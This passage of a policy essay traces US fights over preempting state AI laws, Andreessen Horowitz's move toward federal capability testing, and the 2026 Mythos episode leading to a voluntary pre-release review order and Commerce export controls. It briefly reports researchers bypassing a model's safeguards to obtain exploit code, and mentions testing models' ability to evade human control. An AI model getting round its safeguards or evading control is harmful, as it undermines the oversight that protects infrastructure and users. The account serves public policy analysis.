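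The margin overstates the opposition. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once the deal had collapsed, as senators often do when they know they have lost. Democrats held 47 seats, so four Republican votes were enough to defeat it. The number of Republicans who objected to it was probably well below 52.

The vote was not a judgment on catastrophic risk either. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws about the most dangerous models, but the senators who decided its fate mostly talked about harms their voters already knew. Cantwell, for example, defended state action on robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

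### Executive Order 14365

Republican leaders considered attaching preemption to the annual defense bill that autumn but gave up in early December. On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. As Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, explains, a president generally can't preempt state law alone, and the order did not try to. Trump instead told officials to put pressure on states:

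- The attorney general was to set up a task force within 30 days whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- Commerce was also to deny certain broadband funds to states on the list, as far as the law allowed, and other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their own grants.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".
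- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace state ones.

In a draft that had leaked in November, the White House attacked California's SB 53 by name and mocked the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a catastrophic risk. It also blamed a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Sacks had made a similar accusation against Anthropic a month earlier. The signed version dropped all of this and singled out only Colorado's law. Bullock saw the change as a minor win for people worried about AI safety, but still thought SB 53 would probably be a target.

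The edit is weak evidence that anyone in the White House had changed their mind about the risk. The AI Action Plan had already warned in July that frontier models might help people make weapons, so the leaked wording would have contradicted the administration's own policy. Whoever removed the wording may have noticed the contradiction, or wanted to avoid an unnecessary fight.

The broadband threat was far larger than the one in the 2025 bill. It concerned money that states had planned to spend on things other than building networks, which Bullock put at more than $21 billion. Congress had divided the program among 56 states and territories, so the average amounts at stake were roughly:

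2025 bill: $500 million ÷ 56 ≈ $9 million

2025 order: $21 billion ÷ 56 = $375 million

States could have avoided the bill's condition by turning down the new money, but under the order a state could lose funds it was already expecting. The threat, however, put the least pressure on California and New York, the two states with frontier safety laws. Bullock quotes Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who had pointed out during the moratorium fight that small conservative states with large rural populations need this money, while California and New York "can afford to take a pass".

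### The constitutional argument

Most of the order's legal theories looked doubtful from the start. The one that a16z had developed in September 2025 relies on the "dormant" commerce clause, the doctrine that Congress's power over interstate commerce limits state laws even when Congress has not acted. In 1970 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona requirement to pack cantaloupes in the state, holding that a state may not impose a burden on interstate commerce that is "clearly excessive" relative to the local benefit. a16z argued that laws such as New York's RAISE Act were unlikely to make people much safer, so the burden they place on interstate commerce would fail this test.

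Bullock's reply is convincing. Whether a safety law will work is a policy judgment that courts usually leave to legislators, and the Court expressly distinguished safety laws in the cantaloupe case. In 2023 it also upheld California's pork rules, despite the argument about outliers, and Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion left little room to challenge a state law that doesn't favor the state's own businesses. A law that exempted only Californian developers would be vulnerable to such a challenge, but the frontier safety laws have no such exemption.

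The FCC theory was even weaker, because the Communications Act gives the commission power over telecommunications, and an AI model is not a telecommunications service. Lawrence Spiwak, a lawyer who strongly supports preemption, called attempts to stretch the act this far "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

The states had a reasonable but uncertain case over the broadband money. Congress had set a formula for distributing the money and had not authorized officials to withhold it over AI laws. A federal court in Rhode Island had recently rejected similar conditions that tied transport grants to immigration enforcement. But the broadband statute makes the government's decisions unusually hard to challenge. Bullock also warned that a delay of several years might discourage a state from legislating, even if it would eventually have won.

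### What the order achieved

Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24 that agencies had missed all three of the order's March 11 deadlines. Commerce had published neither its list nor its broadband conditions, and the FTC had not issued its statement. The FCC's deadline ran from the publication of Commerce's list, so that period had not begun. Meanwhile, the White House was calling legislators in Republican states about bills it disliked. Some Republicans resisted, including Florida Governor Ron DeSantis, who pointed out in December that an executive order cannot preempt a state legislature.

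On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed statement that federal law "impliedly preempted" a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. The FTC reasoned that a ban on algorithmic discrimination could force a model to give false answers, which would deceive consumers. Bullock had doubted this argument months earlier because Colorado prohibited only discrimination that was already unlawful.

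By then Colorado had already changed its law. xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the original, but Polis signed a milder replacement on May 14, before any court ruled. The suits may have hastened the change, but they weren't the only cause, since Polis and other Colorado politicians had wanted to change the act for some time.

In Minnesota, xAI challenged a ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Justice Department filed in support of the company. On September 4, a federal judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The company appealed. Neither case concerned weapons or loss of control, so the courts had not yet ruled on whether a state may regulate catastrophic risk from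 AI.

In June the head of the agency that runs the broadband program promised guidance "this summer" on about $20 billion of its money, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Keith (2026) wrote in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* that on September 30 states were still waiting to hear how they could use all of it. The delay is similar to the one Bullock had described, but nobody has shown that it made a state drop an AI bill.

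### The framework of March 2026

In his order, Trump had also asked Sacks and Kratsios to recommend a federal law. The White House published their recommendations on March 20 as the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which runs about three pages under seven headings. Six cover federal policy on subjects including children's safety, creators' rights and job training. Under the seventh, the White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens".

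Under the framework, states could not "regulate AI development", which the White House called inherently interstate and important to foreign policy and national security. They also could not penalize developers for a third party's unlawful use of a model, or unduly burden people's use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it. States would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children and consumers, their zoning powers over data centers, and control over how their own agencies use AI.

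According to Kraus (2026), in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, this would be more likely to override SB 53's duty to publish and follow a safety plan than its duty to report serious incidents. Safety plans cover how a company builds a model, while many incidents happen after release, so the reporting duty might survive.

The only recommendation that deals directly with dangerous frontier models is that Congress should ensure that national security agencies have "sufficient technical capacity to understand frontier AI model capabilities" and any related national security considerations. The agencies should then plan how to "mitigate potential concerns", partly by consulting developers. The recommendation appears under a heading about American communities, alongside recommendations on household electricity bills and scams against the elderly.

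Kratsios later said the aim was for agencies to have "the expertise and the skills" to evaluate models, which implies some testing. But the recommendation would not require developers to submit models, report test results or fix faults. Unlike the AI Action Plan, published eight months earlier, it does not mention CAISI, weapons or cyberattacks. The White House also asked Congress not to create any new federal body with power to make AI rules.

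### "Essentially nothing"

The main objection, which Zvi Mowshowitz stated in *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, was that the White House would override state laws "in the most important places" and replace them with "essentially nothing". He pointed out that the White House proposed no federal transparency rule, though transparency is the core of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. He could have accepted a well-written bill that left state laws on frontier risks in place.

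Neil Chilson called the White House's proposal a "serious framework" and praised all seven sections, according to Mowshowitz. The framework would stop states from penalizing a developer whose model helped somebody else commit a crime. Supporters could answer that ordinary law would still apply, but this provision would keep states from using it against developers in cases of catastrophic misuse. The White House thus wanted to limit both the states' rules before release and liability, the usual light-touch alternative, and it proposed no federal version of either for frontier developers.

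"Essentially nothing" overstates how much the public would lose in the short run. Bullock notes that every frontier developer already publishes the kind of safety plan that SB 53 requires. Without the state laws, companies would probably keep publishing plans for a while, but no state could fine them for breaking their promises. Illinois would probably also lose the outside audits due to begin in 2028, which are harder to replace because companies have less reason to arrange them voluntarily.

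### Whether defeat forced a bargain

A moratorium with no federal rules attached had failed in a budget bill, where Republicans needed no Democratic votes. An ordinary bill would need 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans had 53 seats. They would have to win over at least seven Democrats while keeping colleagues such as Blackburn, and they could hardly do that by offering only to abolish state laws. Kedem had said that preemption didn't legally require matching federal rules, so the pressure to offer some was mostly political.

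The dates fit this explanation fairly well.

| Date | What would happen to state laws | What supporters offered in return |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025, Senate bill | Ten-year pause in states that took the money | $500 million for broadband |
| Late June 2025, Cruz–Blackburn deal | Five-year pause, with exemptions | The same money, and room for some child-safety and consumer laws |
| November 2025, leaked draft order | Lawsuits and loss of funds | A future federal law, with no mention of children |
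| December 2025, signed order | The same | A future federal law protecting children, creators and communities |
| March 2026, framework | A ban on regulating AI development | Federal measures under six headings, including one clause on frontier models |

Sacks and Kratsios had supported the moratorium in June 2025, and the order assigned them to draft the recommendations published nine months later. On the night of the 99–1 vote, Cantwell had said Congress could now "provide a new federal framework". When the White House produced one, she said it "identifies key areas to address", Kraus reports, while Cruz and House Speaker Mike Johnson supported it. Mowshowitz read the framework as an admission that a moratorium plus a few child-safety rules would not pass.

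The December 2025 order fits less well with the idea that supporters concluded in July that they needed to bargain, because they would then have had little reason to begin with lawsuits and funding threats. They seem to have first tried to get preemption without making concessions, and to have made a fuller offer only as the agencies were missing their deadlines.

Bargaining also doesn't explain why catastrophic risk became part of the offer. The Republicans who had defeated the moratorium wanted protection for children, consumers and creators, and the White House added those subjects first. Blackburn's own bill, according to Steptoe, would give chatbot developers a legal duty of care, let people sue them, and leave stronger state child-safety laws in place.

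Some supporters of overriding state laws included catastrophic risk in their proposals sooner. Andreessen Horowitz suggested federal testing for weapons risks in its December 2025 roadmap. In June 2026, two House members from opposite parties proposed that large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks in exchange for a three-year halt to state regulation of model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

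## How Andreessen Horowitz came to support federal testing

In March 2025, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) sent the White House recommendations on AI policy. Its published summary included no proposal for government tests for dangerous abilities. By December, the firm had suggested that a federal office run such tests. The change matters partly because officials listen to the firm. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reported that top White House officials and senior Republican congressional aides regularly call a16z before anyone else outside government about moves that could affect tech companies' AI plans.

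### Casado and marginal risk

Andreessen Horowitz later based its case for testing on an idea that its partner Martin Casado promoted eleven weeks after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In *a16z partner Martin Casado*, Casado (2024) argued that regulators should focus on marginal risk, which he defined as "a new class of risk, introduced by a new technology" that existing policy cannot handle. His example was the early internet, which brought computer worms and left the United States more exposed than countries that relied less on computers.

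Researchers who test models usually give "marginal risk" a simpler meaning, the danger a model adds to what people could already do. Suppose 1,000 people attempt a harmful laboratory task, and 20 succeed with only a search engine, while 30 succeed if they also have a model.

marginal risk = 3% − 2% = 1 percentage point

The subtraction is fair because 20 of the 30 would have succeeded without the model. Casado's definition is harder to meet, since a model could make an old crime ten times as common without creating a new class of risk.

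Even the simpler version has a problem with its baseline. If evaluators compare each new model with search plus the previous model, they may find that each one raises the success rate by one percentage point. After five models, 70 people in 1,000 would succeed instead of 20, although no single release had added much.

Rare disasters are harder still to measure. Suppose a model raises the chance of a successful attack from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, that 1,000 people try, and that a success kills a million people. The expected number of additional deaths is:

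1,000 × 0.00002 × 1,000,000 = 20,000

No feasible trial would detect that change. In the 2025 laboratory study of novices, 77 people had access to chatbots. Even if all of them had failed, the researchers could not have ruled out a true success rate of almost 4 percent, more than a thousand times the rate in this example.

Officials also need a policy to follow until researchers can measure the risks. Casado wanted to keep the existing rules until researchers understood the marginal risks, and he complained that discussion of them still rested on "research questions and hypotheticals". He noted that many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far stronger models had since been in use for years with "minimal effects on the threat landscape". GPT-2 is a fair example of a false alarm, but it is weak evidence about models with abilities that its successors did not yet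 have in 2024.

Casado wanted "real, thorough research" on marginal risk but did not propose who should do it. AI companies have little reason to publish bad results about their own products, and some of the knowledge needed to judge a weapons plan is classified. A government testing office is an obvious choice to do this research, so someone who accepted Casado's argument could support one without changing their view of the danger. In January 2026, a16z listed how to define marginal risk as "an open question in AI policy today" when advertising a podcast in which Casado discussed it.

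### From the March recommendations to the December roadmap

One part of the December roadmap had appeared in February 2025, when Perault (2025) argued in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* that any laws on the "design, construction, and performance of AI models" should be federal. The following month, Ramaswamy and colleagues mentioned evaluation tools in their recommendations to the White House, but only as something a new national institute would lend to start-ups and researchers.

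Later that year, in Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, the podcaster Nathan Labenz asked Perault about irreversible harm. He asked what good a fine would do if a laboratory leak had caused the COVID pandemic and killed ten million people. Perault asked in reply how many constraints governments had placed on biological research since the pandemic. He thought societies tolerate research on dangerous viruses because the same work helps stop them.

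Perault admitted that he did not know the law on biological research, which does not support his argument. American laboratories already had to register to hold the most dangerous pathogens, and in May 2025 President Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the same order that dealt with DNA screening. Perault had a better argument against safety plans, though it is a reason to test products. He said the plans might prevent very few incidents because a company can publish a protocol and still release an unsafe product.

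Perault and Labenz also disagreed about rules that would cover only five to fifteen companies. Supporters see the narrow scope as a concession to start-ups. Perault called it "the thing we fear most" because a16z wants small companies to compete at the frontier, and he thought such rules would help keep the market concentrated.

In September, McCune restated the firm's principles with no sign of change. He wanted government to "default to permissionless innovation" and complained of "dramatic speculation about AI turning into killer robots". He praised the AI Action Plan but did not mention its weapons tests. Two of his comparisons weaken his argument. He wanted start-ups to experiment as freely as in medical trials, but a drug company needs the government's permission to begin human trials and again to sell the drug. He also presented the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 as a solution to conflicting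 state rules, but that act led to the federal board that shut out new airlines for decades.

Three months later, a16z suggested that Congress direct a technical federal office to "identify, test, and benchmark" national security capabilities, in consultation with independent experts. Its two examples were the use of AI in chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear attacks and a model's ability to evade human control.

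The second example is more surprising because Marc Andreessen had called the idea of AI turning on people a category error in 2023, and the White House had left loss of control off its list of tests in July 2025. On this point a16z's suggestion was broader than the administration's program. It does not prove that the firm had come to fear loss of control, since a sceptic might support the test in order to show that the danger was not real.

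| | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal testing for dangerous abilities | Not in the published summary | "One option" for Congress |
| Evaluation tools for start-ups | Yes | Yes |
| Mandatory disclosure | Not in the published summary | Basic facts about the more powerful base models |
| Who regulates model development | The federal government | The federal government |
| Who polices harmful use | States and federal agencies, under existing law, with new laws where there are gaps | The same |

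The disclosures were thin, and none would show whether a model could help make a weapon. A developer would state who built the model, when it was released, what period its training data covers, its intended uses, the kinds of input and output it handles, the languages it supports, and its terms of use. The firm compared this to a nutrition label. Perault had explained to Labenz that the date of the training data is useful because a user who asks the model about last night's basketball game will know not to trust the answer.

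a16z defended the short list partly on constitutional grounds, because courts may strike down compelled statements that are controversial or not purely factual. That is a reasonable objection to making companies forecast long-run harm. It is weaker against making them publish the results of tests they have already run.

The firm would also exempt "less powerful" models. But in a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup*, released the same month, Perault and the investor Guido Appenzeller argued against using compute or training cost to decide which developers a law should cover. Congress would need another way to identify powerful models, and the best candidate is probably the kind of capability test the firm had just suggested.

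### Does AI add no new cyber risk?

In the roadmap, a16z also claimed that AI "does not create net-new incremental risk" in cyberspace, because it strengthens both attackers and defenders. A few lines earlier, the firm had warned that AI lets people with minimal technical skills carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. The two statements are compatible only if defenders improve as much as attackers, and at about the same time.

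Take a hospital with 500 computers, and suppose that each week an attacker has a 0.1 percent chance of finding a usable flaw in any one of them. The attacker needs only one:

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

If AI doubles the attacker's chance on each computer, the result is much worse for a hospital that has not changed its defenses:

1 − 0.998^500 ≈ 63%

A hospital that uses AI to remove half of its flaws gets back to 39 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the gains need not cancel out. Even if the average network became no easier to attack, the slowest ones could become much easier.

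Anne Neuberger, an adviser to the firm, had been a deputy national security adviser under President Biden. In a16z's *Cyber Resilience in an AI World* in March 2026, she said that AI makes attacks "far easier" and leaves defenders who don't use it "in a much worse position". Sam Jones, whose company builds tools for both attack and defense, said that AI had mostly sped up known methods the year before but was now helping to create new ones. Neuberger still expected defenders to gain more from AI than attackers, because defenders' work is harder and they do much of it by hand.

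Jai Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal and policy officer, said in the same conversation that criminals adopt new tools immediately while legal and reputational worries hold defenders back. He also identified a "net new risk" after Jones described how small errors by AI security tools can compound across a large company.

Anthropic's Mythos model, announced two weeks later, illustrates this. The Brennan Center says it can help banks, utilities and hospitals find and patch software flaws, but could also help attackers exploit them. Attackers and defenders may find a flaw equally easily, but defenders then have to install a patch on every affected machine.

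a16z may turn out to be right in the long run. Its mistake was to present as a fact about the technology something that depends on how quickly hospitals and water companies update their systems. Its own requests to Congress suggest that it saw the problem: it wanted antitrust exceptions so that AI companies could share information about misuse, and looser rules on validating models so that banks could adopt AI defenses sooner. Defenders who were certain to keep pace would not need this help.

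### What the firm said in 2026

McCune and Perault went further in April 2026, in a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, where McCune said that making CAISI permanent was "relatively non-controversial at this point". He brought it up while they were discussing what might persuade Democrats to vote for a federal AI law, which suggests that he saw it at least partly as a concession.

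The pair also praised the White House's March framework. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* welcomed it too, but regretted that it did not call for safety testing or transparency requirements for frontier companies. Perault, by contrast, was pleased that the framework had few proposals about development. If testing had been a high priority for a16z, its absence would have been an obvious criticism to make.

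Perault wanted CAISI to offer many benchmarks, because a few large companies might shape a single one to suit themselves. Start-ups could test their models cheaply, and consumers could compare the results. Such comparisons might work well for reliability or privacy, but they do not work for weapons, because the victims of a biological attack are not the customers who chose the model.

He also made clear that he would oppose requiring developers to reach a set score on a government test before releasing a model. "We hear that as licensing," he said. The word fits, since the government could then block a release. But he applied it to voluntary certification that gives a company some protection from lawsuits too, while conceding that licensing was "probably not exactly the right term". He worried that start-ups unable to afford certification would have to compete against protected incumbents.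 The affordable tests he had just proposed would partly solve this problem.

The firm opposed state rules on model development as strongly as before. A week before the podcast, *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) argued that a patchwork of state laws would make it harder for start-ups to compete, and that judges rarely have the data to weigh the costs and benefits of such laws.

In July, a16z published a podcast under the title "AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet". In it, Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini (2026), in *Steven Sinofsky*, discussed the argument of Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, that governments were rushing to regulate AI before they understood it and that existing laws might already cover many of the risks. The firm notes that its podcasts express the views of the individuals who speak, so this is weak evidence of a16z's own position. (Marc Andreessen is no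 better a guide here: Coinlive describes a long post of his on AI regulation as satire that argued both sides.)

Sinofsky's view is compatible with the roadmap, because a testing office would help governments understand the technology. But the word "yet" implies that some evidence would be enough to justify a new rule, and Casado had never specified what result would do so.

Four days before that podcast, two House Republicans and several cosponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set uniform national standards, as a16z had long wanted, but also require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. McCune and Perault had criticized safety frameworks and audits in April. The firm does not appear to have taken a public position on the bill.

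### Where the firm moved

a16z moved furthest on the choice of instrument. In early 2025 it relied on existing law, with new laws to fill any gaps, and by the end of the year it had added federal testing and a short list of mandatory disclosures. It continued to oppose safety plans, audits and minimum scores for release.

Andreessen Horowitz changed its position a little on whether catastrophic risk is real, from warning against "speculative fear" to considering CBRN attacks and loss of human control worth measuring. Its claim about cyber risk is evidence against this shift.

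Andreessen Horowitz's view of which level of government should act hardly changed. Ten months before the roadmap, Perault had argued that Congress should regulate model development and that the states should have the main role in regulating harmful use. The testing office added to the federal government's responsibilities.

The firm also did not accept binding limits on release. It wants Congress to require developers to disclose some basic facts about a model, but it has not explained what the government should do if a test finds that the model can help someone make a weapon.

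## Mythos and the 2026 order on voluntary review before release

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to offer to the public because it was too good at hacking. No federal rule covered such a case, so the company decided who could use the model. Officials spent the next four months arguing over how much say the government should have in such decisions.

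### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said Mythos could outdo "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times. Mythos found nearly all the flaws without human guidance and worked out ways to exploit many of them.

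Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software, so they could repair their systems before other developers had similar models. Bailey (2026), in *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready*, reports that the Firefox team used Mythos to fix more security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months combined.

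Companies with early access warned that Mythos could undermine the security of critical American infrastructure, according to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026). CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives.

The administration first used informal pressure. According to *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, Ramsden and colleagues, 2026), it blocked Anthropic on April 30 from giving more companies access to Mythos, citing national security and a shortage of computing power. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, called this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for a single model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, but officials examined the expansion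 of its access program less closely.

### From drug approval to a voluntary order

On May 5, Politico reported that the White House was circulating a 16-page draft executive order on cybersecurity, open models, federal contracts and review of the most capable models before release. The next day Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said officials were considering a process in which developers would release models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). Like drug approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), such a process would put the burden of proof on the developer, the opposite of permissionless innovation.

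The White House backed away from the idea that evening, when its chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wrote that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". By May 8 the draft no longer required government approval, according to Bloomberg's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026). Officials had also considered requiring early access for the government, or making review a condition of federal contracts, but The Daily Signal's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* reported that only voluntary vetting remained.

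The table shows what the main participants wanted, as reported by TechCentral.ie, Kahn and The Portland Medium.

| Who | Position on new models |
|---|---|
| Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy Emil Michael | Tighter limits on models like Mythos, partly to keep them from China |
| Wiles and Bessent | A voluntary framework |
| Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters | Government testing and approval before release |
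| Anthropic and OpenAI | In favor of voluntary review |
| Some AI companies | A shorter review, such as 14 days |
| David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg | Against signing the May draft |

The White House invited company leaders to a signing on May 21. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Trump called it off about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already in the air. He said the order could get in the way of America's lead over China. Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg had each spoken to him since the previous evening. Sacks had attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it, but he then told Trump that voluntary vetting would work as a licensing regime in practice and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory.

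Musk's and Zuckerberg's companies both develop advanced models and would have been candidates for the review. But Musk's company xAI had made a testing agreement with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, on May 5 (Görgen 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*), so Musk is unlikely to have objected to voluntary testing itself.

Wiles, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, revived the order within two weeks. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, AI companies and Sacks had complained that a 90-day review was too long for such a fast-moving industry. Executives at several of the largest companies also warned that the White House could not put off an order forever, since their models were becoming more powerful. Sacks joined a White House meeting on June 1 by phone. That night Trump decided that enough of the industry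 would accept a 30-day review, and signed Executive Order 14409 the next day.

The shorter period also reduced the government's workload. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute had pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months, or two a month. The average number under review at once is the number arriving each month times the length of the review:

2 models a month × 3 months = 6 models under review

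2 models a month × 1 month = 2 models under review

The May draft, published in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, is almost identical to the final order except for the length of the review. On June 2, Sacks praised the signed order because it "expressly forbids" a new licensing system, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). But the draft he had helped to stop contained the same sentence disclaiming licensing. The shorter review may have satisfied him, or he may have seen that he could not block the order a second time.

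### How the order works

The final text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up the review. It has four steps:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests of what models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
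2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the developer's secrets.
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These partners get early access so that they can help secure critical infrastructure.

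The 30 days come before the first limited release, so the public may have to wait longer while the partners use the model. Many news reports described the period as a wait before public release. "Up to" also makes 30 days a maximum, so a developer could offer less.

The threshold depends on what a model can do, which addresses the complaint that the computing threshold in Biden's 2023 order was a poor proxy for danger. But because the new threshold is secret, developers can't calculate in advance whether they will reach it, as they could with Biden's. It also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it, though CAISI could still test that model by agreement.

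Trump also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, with AI companies and infrastructure operators taking part voluntarily. It would coordinate the search for flaws so that teams did not get in each other's way, check that reported flaws were real, and decide which repairs were most urgent. This may be the most useful part of the order, because a model that finds thousands of flaws can overwhelm the people who fix them. But the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget. It also warned that collecting so much sensitive information could attract attackers, a danger that Representative Nancy Mace had raised about Biden's reporting rule.

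Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory license or approval for new models. This is weaker than Sacks suggested, because it prevents officials from using section 3 as authority for a license but does not stop them from requiring one under another law. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already had.

Five leading developers already had testing agreements with CAISI, so CSIS doubted that the order would change much in practice.

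### The Commerce Department's letter

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners. On June 12, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a license before any foreign national could use either model, including its own employees in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company shut off both models for everyone to ensure it complied. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

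Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Reuters reported that Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. According to the administration, Anthropic had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously. Politico reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

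Anthropic replied with an argument that light-touch advocates usually make, about marginal risk. It reported that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, had found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If those tests were sound, the Amazon method gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, while Lutnick's letter had given no details of the danger.

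The letter was also legally novel, because Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on both a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies and a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries. Commerce had advised in three earlier opinions that using software remotely does not count as an export, and Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate such use. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

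Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps. On June 26 he let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5. The list included over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and access to Fable returned the next day.

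Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon method in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious ways around those safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for government tests.

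OpenAI received no such letter, but it did much the same at the government's request. On June 26 it released its next models, the GPT-5.6 series, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on the framework under Trump's order. OpenAI was already following the framework's main steps before the framework existed.

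### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by early August but decided not to publish it. Trump's order had made the benchmark and the threshold secret, but not the framework. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said the government would not share details with everyone merely because they were unclassified.

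OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft of the framework, according to The Next Web. On August 4 the White House reviewed the framework with a larger group that included Meta and Nvidia. Forlini reported in *Baffling White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that only companies that might take part would learn the details. Those at the meeting agreed to this arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

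Outsiders knew that a voluntary review existed and that large developers had accepted it, but they knew little about its details beyond the outline in the June order. The White House did not disclose which models the review covered, what the threshold was or who the trusted partners were.

The secrecy was hardest on smaller developers. A company that doesn't know the threshold can't tell investors or customers whether to expect a delay, while the companies that commented on the draft had a chance to shape the process. Light-touch advocates had warned for years that AI rules would favor incumbents. Here the advantage came from unequal access to the rules rather than from compliance costs, which a revenue threshold could limit. The government could have published the unclassified parts with very little downside.

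### Informal pressure or a modest law

Frazier and Rozenshtein argued on May 26 that opponents of the order had hurt themselves by stopping it. Without a settled process, they wrote, officials would deal with companies through back channels, and a crisis would lead to overreach. They quoted Dean Ball, who had helped draft the AI Action Plan, as calling this alternative "opaque and essentially lawless". Lutnick sent his letter 17 days later.

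The June controls constrained Anthropic more than a modest law probably would have. A review of up to 30 days delays a product before anyone is using it, whereas Lutnick's letter led Anthropic to withdraw, within hours, a model it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Even under SB 1047, which light-touch advocates had fought as too strict, California's attorney general would have had to persuade a court before stopping a release. Anthropic had also worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but this did not protect it from the controls.

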